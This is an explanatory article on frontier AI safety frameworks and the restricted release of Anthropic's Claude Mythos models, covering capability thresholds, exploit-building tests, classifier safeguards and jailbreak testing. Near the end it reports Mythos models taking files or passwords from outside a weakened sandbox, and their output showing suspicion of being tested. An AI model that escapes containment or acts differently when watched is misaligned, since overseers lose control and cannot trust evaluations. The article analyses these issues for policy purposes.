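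A second threshold covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In April 2026 it applied to models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anthropic admitted that Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed it on a very literal reading, because they made such teams more productive in general. The company judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it in the intended sense. Experts found the model good at combining published research but bad at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

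Anthropic changed the wording in May. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists with the expertise the team would otherwise need. The new wording describes the danger better, but rewriting a threshold weeks after a model arguably met it gives outsiders a reason to doubt the next threshold.

The threshold for automated AI research depends even more on judgement. A model would cross it by doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that the pace of progress had less than doubled, partly because new ideas also need computing power. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

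Anthropic originally used "AI Safety Level" to describe both models and sets of safeguards. Since October 2024 it has used the term only for safeguards, so that it can match them to particular capabilities instead of broad classes of model. This brings the term closer to biosafety levels.

### Three descriptions of one danger

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set thresholds for much the same danger.

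| Company | Who would get help | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Give meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, towards creating a known biological or chemical threat |
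| Google DeepMind (first level) | Actors with low to medium resources | Give enough help in reference scenarios to add expected harm on a severe scale |

None of the three thresholds sets a test score, so whether a model crosses one depends on how the company interprets words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully". It also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's testers used a 2023 baseline, when some of the help was already available. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people would try to make a weapon as well as on the model, so it is closer to a risk category, while the other two are closer to hazard categories.

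The companies differ more on cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for them, but Anthropic does not. Its older policy listed cyber operations as a capability under active assessment. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic dropped the references from the February 2026 version without explanation, perhaps because it thought such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

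In its original policy, Anthropic promised to add certain safeguards if its models reached certain levels of ability, and implied that it would pause development if it couldn't. The version it adopted on 24 February 2026 no longer implies that it would pause.

Anthropic's capability thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests alone didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported didn't settle the question either. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but its case was weak when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one.

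Anthropic also worried about acting alone. The safeguards it had used since May 2025 were affordable, but some of those it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It feared that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

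Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also promises to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. The old promise had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones, and they would rather a company admit its limits than retain a promise it won't follow. But they report that some people had understood the promise as binding and lost trust in the company. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they fear that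 other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

Ambiguity about a capability threshold is a good reason to distrust a sharp line, but a company can also respond by widening its safety margin, as boiler engineers did with their safety factor of 5. Anthropic's first policy included such a margin, which the company replaced in 2024 with more general requirements because evaluators could not predict how large the margin should be.

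### The decision to restrict Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on the day the new policy came out. They soon learned that it could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to do something the software should not allow.

Anthropic says it did not set out to give Claude Mythos Preview its ability to find software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. They work at Anthropic, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. A model "not explicitly trained" for this could also have seen plenty of security material in its ordinary training text. Still, the explanation is plausible,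 because finding flaws overlaps considerably with ordinary debugging.

The improvement was sudden. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. But the model also found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, during a search of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning.

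On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected organisations for defensive work. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon and wanted defenders to repair important software first. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later wrote that the model's skill at building exploits and combining them into complete attacks was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

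Anthropic's decision to withhold the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a footnote in the system card. The best-known case of a company withholding a model because of a capability therefore happened outside that company's system of capability thresholds. The case is good evidence that a developer can recognise a hazardous capability before anyone builds a product with it, but much weaker evidence for setting thresholds in advance, since Anthropic's policy had none for the capability that prompted the decision. Such a decision also binds no one, including the company that makes it, so Anthropic could have reversed it at any time.

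### Outside tests and the sceptics

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

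The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. The model failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment in those first tests. In later tests, the version that Anthropic gave its partners completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

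In November 2025, the Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the new trend, according to The Decoder.

Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, while others relied on tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On harder tests of exploit-building, the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was clearly better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI put that version about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is evidence about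 risk under particular conditions, which included OpenAI's safeguards, and is weaker evidence of what the model could do.

The sceptics had a better case on finding flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw is probably easier than searching a whole program for one. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

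Epoch AI also counted 21 organisations' recorded flaws in the two most serious classes. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so some of the rise may reflect the money spent on searching. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less certain.

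XBOW (2026), a security company with early access, called the model "a brain without a body". The model was very good at reading source code, but an attack on a live website also requires tools to carry out the model's plans. Testing the model alone could therefore understate what a well-equipped attacker would achieve with it.

### One model in two configurations

In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names: Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, for organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

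Anthropic had outlined this approach in April, when it sorted cybersecurity requests into three groups. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for a computer worm. Some people have a good reason to ask for an exploit, but misuse could do serious harm. Requests to find flaws are usually legitimate. Anthropic monitored all three groups in Mythos Preview without blocking any, and planned to block requests for worms and many requests for exploits in public models.

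With its classifiers on, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, though these testers did not try to evade the classifiers. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch people before they cause large-scale harm.

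The deliberately broad safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but at first they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including those from legitimate researchers. Keeping the stronger configuration from most people also limited its value for security. A security executive quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) argued that a capability limited to 200 organisations, roughly the number of partners by then, barely helps the industry defend itself.

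Anthropic kept the same split in later versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was available to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic let security teams apply for three levels of access. In November, its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described one model with two sets of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

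### What carries the category

Anthropic's precautions attach to several different things.

| Precaution | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Keeping all traffic for 30 days to detect attacks | Any model with Mythos-level capabilities, in either configuration |
| Protecting the weights from theft | The underlying model |
| Passing risky requests to a weaker model | Fable |
| Checking the customer before giving access | Organisations that apply for Mythos |

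The shared capability is the reason for all four, and Anthropic calls both configurations "Mythos-class". The configuration determines what a particular customer can get. An inspector who examined only Fable would find a product that rarely helps with hacking, and might not ask how well Anthropic guards the weights. Classifying by capability alone would put the shop owner's marketing email in the same category as a simulated break-in.

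The arrangement also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a model cannot distinguish a maintainer from a thief. Fable passes the riskiest requests from both to a weaker model, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. For Mythos, Anthropic identifies each customer before their first request. This provides the kind of context the model lacks, though it won't stop a dishonest employee of an approved company or someone who steals an account.

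A narrow product can replace some of this vetting. Companies outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a service that scans code for flaws and tracks their fixes. These customers get a code scanner with the same underlying capability, but not open-ended access to the model. This is the best support in the Mythos case for classifying products.

Safeguards aimed at users do much less to limit what the model does by itself. Help Net Security reports a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), where most tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Over the same period the models got better at finding flaws, so a label based on capability alone would have missed the large drop in their propensity to escape.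 But suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the output of both 5.2 configurations than in that of other recent Claude models, so their behaviour in real use may be worse than the test suggests.

All of this depends on Anthropic running the model itself. After the June release, Anthropic suspended and later restored access to both configurations. If the company published the weights, users could switch off the classifiers, and the difference between Fable and Mythos would disappear.

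### Mathematics that attacks and defends

A classifier can recognise an exploit fairly easily, but it is harder to predict where mathematical research will lead. Suppose a company asks a model to prove that a new encryption method is secure. The model proves that one version is secure but finds a faster way to break another.

The best earlier attack on that version took 2^n steps for a key of n bits. For the new attack,

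number of steps = n^(log₂ n)

For a 1,024-bit key, the formula gives 1,024^10, or 2^100, steps. That is far fewer than the 2^1,024 steps of the earlier attack, but still far too many for any computer. For a 256-bit key, it gives 256^8, or 2^64, steps, which a well-funded attacker could manage. The same discovery would therefore break the security of a product that uses 256-bit keys, but not of one that uses 1,024-bit keys.

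Testing the model beforehand would not have separated the attack from the proof, because both come from general mathematical ability applied to the same subject. A mathematician who tries to prove that a system is secure may discover that it isn't. A developer that removed this ability to prevent the attack would also lose the proof and the warning about the weaker version.

The company could instead keep the attack secret while people switched to longer keys. Like the American controls on nuclear weapons data, secrecy would stop working once somebody else made the same discovery. Safeguards that stop the AI from helping with new attacks would apply to the capability itself, but they would be hard to design if they also had to let researchers test whether a new system is secure.

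### Recorded flaws and actual attacks

A rise in the number of known flaws does not by itself show that a capability is causing harm, because attackers may never use most of them. The security executive quoted by Help Net Security in June said that the number of flaws recorded each year had grown from around 6,500 to over 48,000 in a decade, before AI played much part, and expected it to keep rising.

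Even if attackers exploit the same share of recorded flaws, though, they will exploit more of them as the total grows. If that share were 2%, a figure used only for illustration, they would exploit 960 flaws in a year with 48,000 recorded. If AI doubled the total and the share stayed the same, they would exploit 1,920. That would be worse for victims, even though attackers were no more likely to exploit the average flaw than before.

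A real count would be less tidy, because attackers need time to use newly recorded flaws and nobody detects every attack. Many flaws also exist for years before anyone records them. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once a defender has found and repaired it, so a rise in recorded flaws can be a sign of improving security if repairs keep up.

Repairs were slow at first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Carlini and colleagues attribute this partly to the time it takes to check reports before sending them to maintainers. The delay matters more as models get better at building exploits, because attackers can use a published flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the repair.

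It is hard to judge whether restricting Mythos Preview worked, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released it to everyone in April. But the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it suggests that a capability threshold for hacking should be set at the ability to turn flaws into working exploits, which is closer to the harm and would restrict fewer defenders. A threshold for finding flaws would cover a great deal of repair work, and Epoch AI found that earlier models were already very good at finding them.
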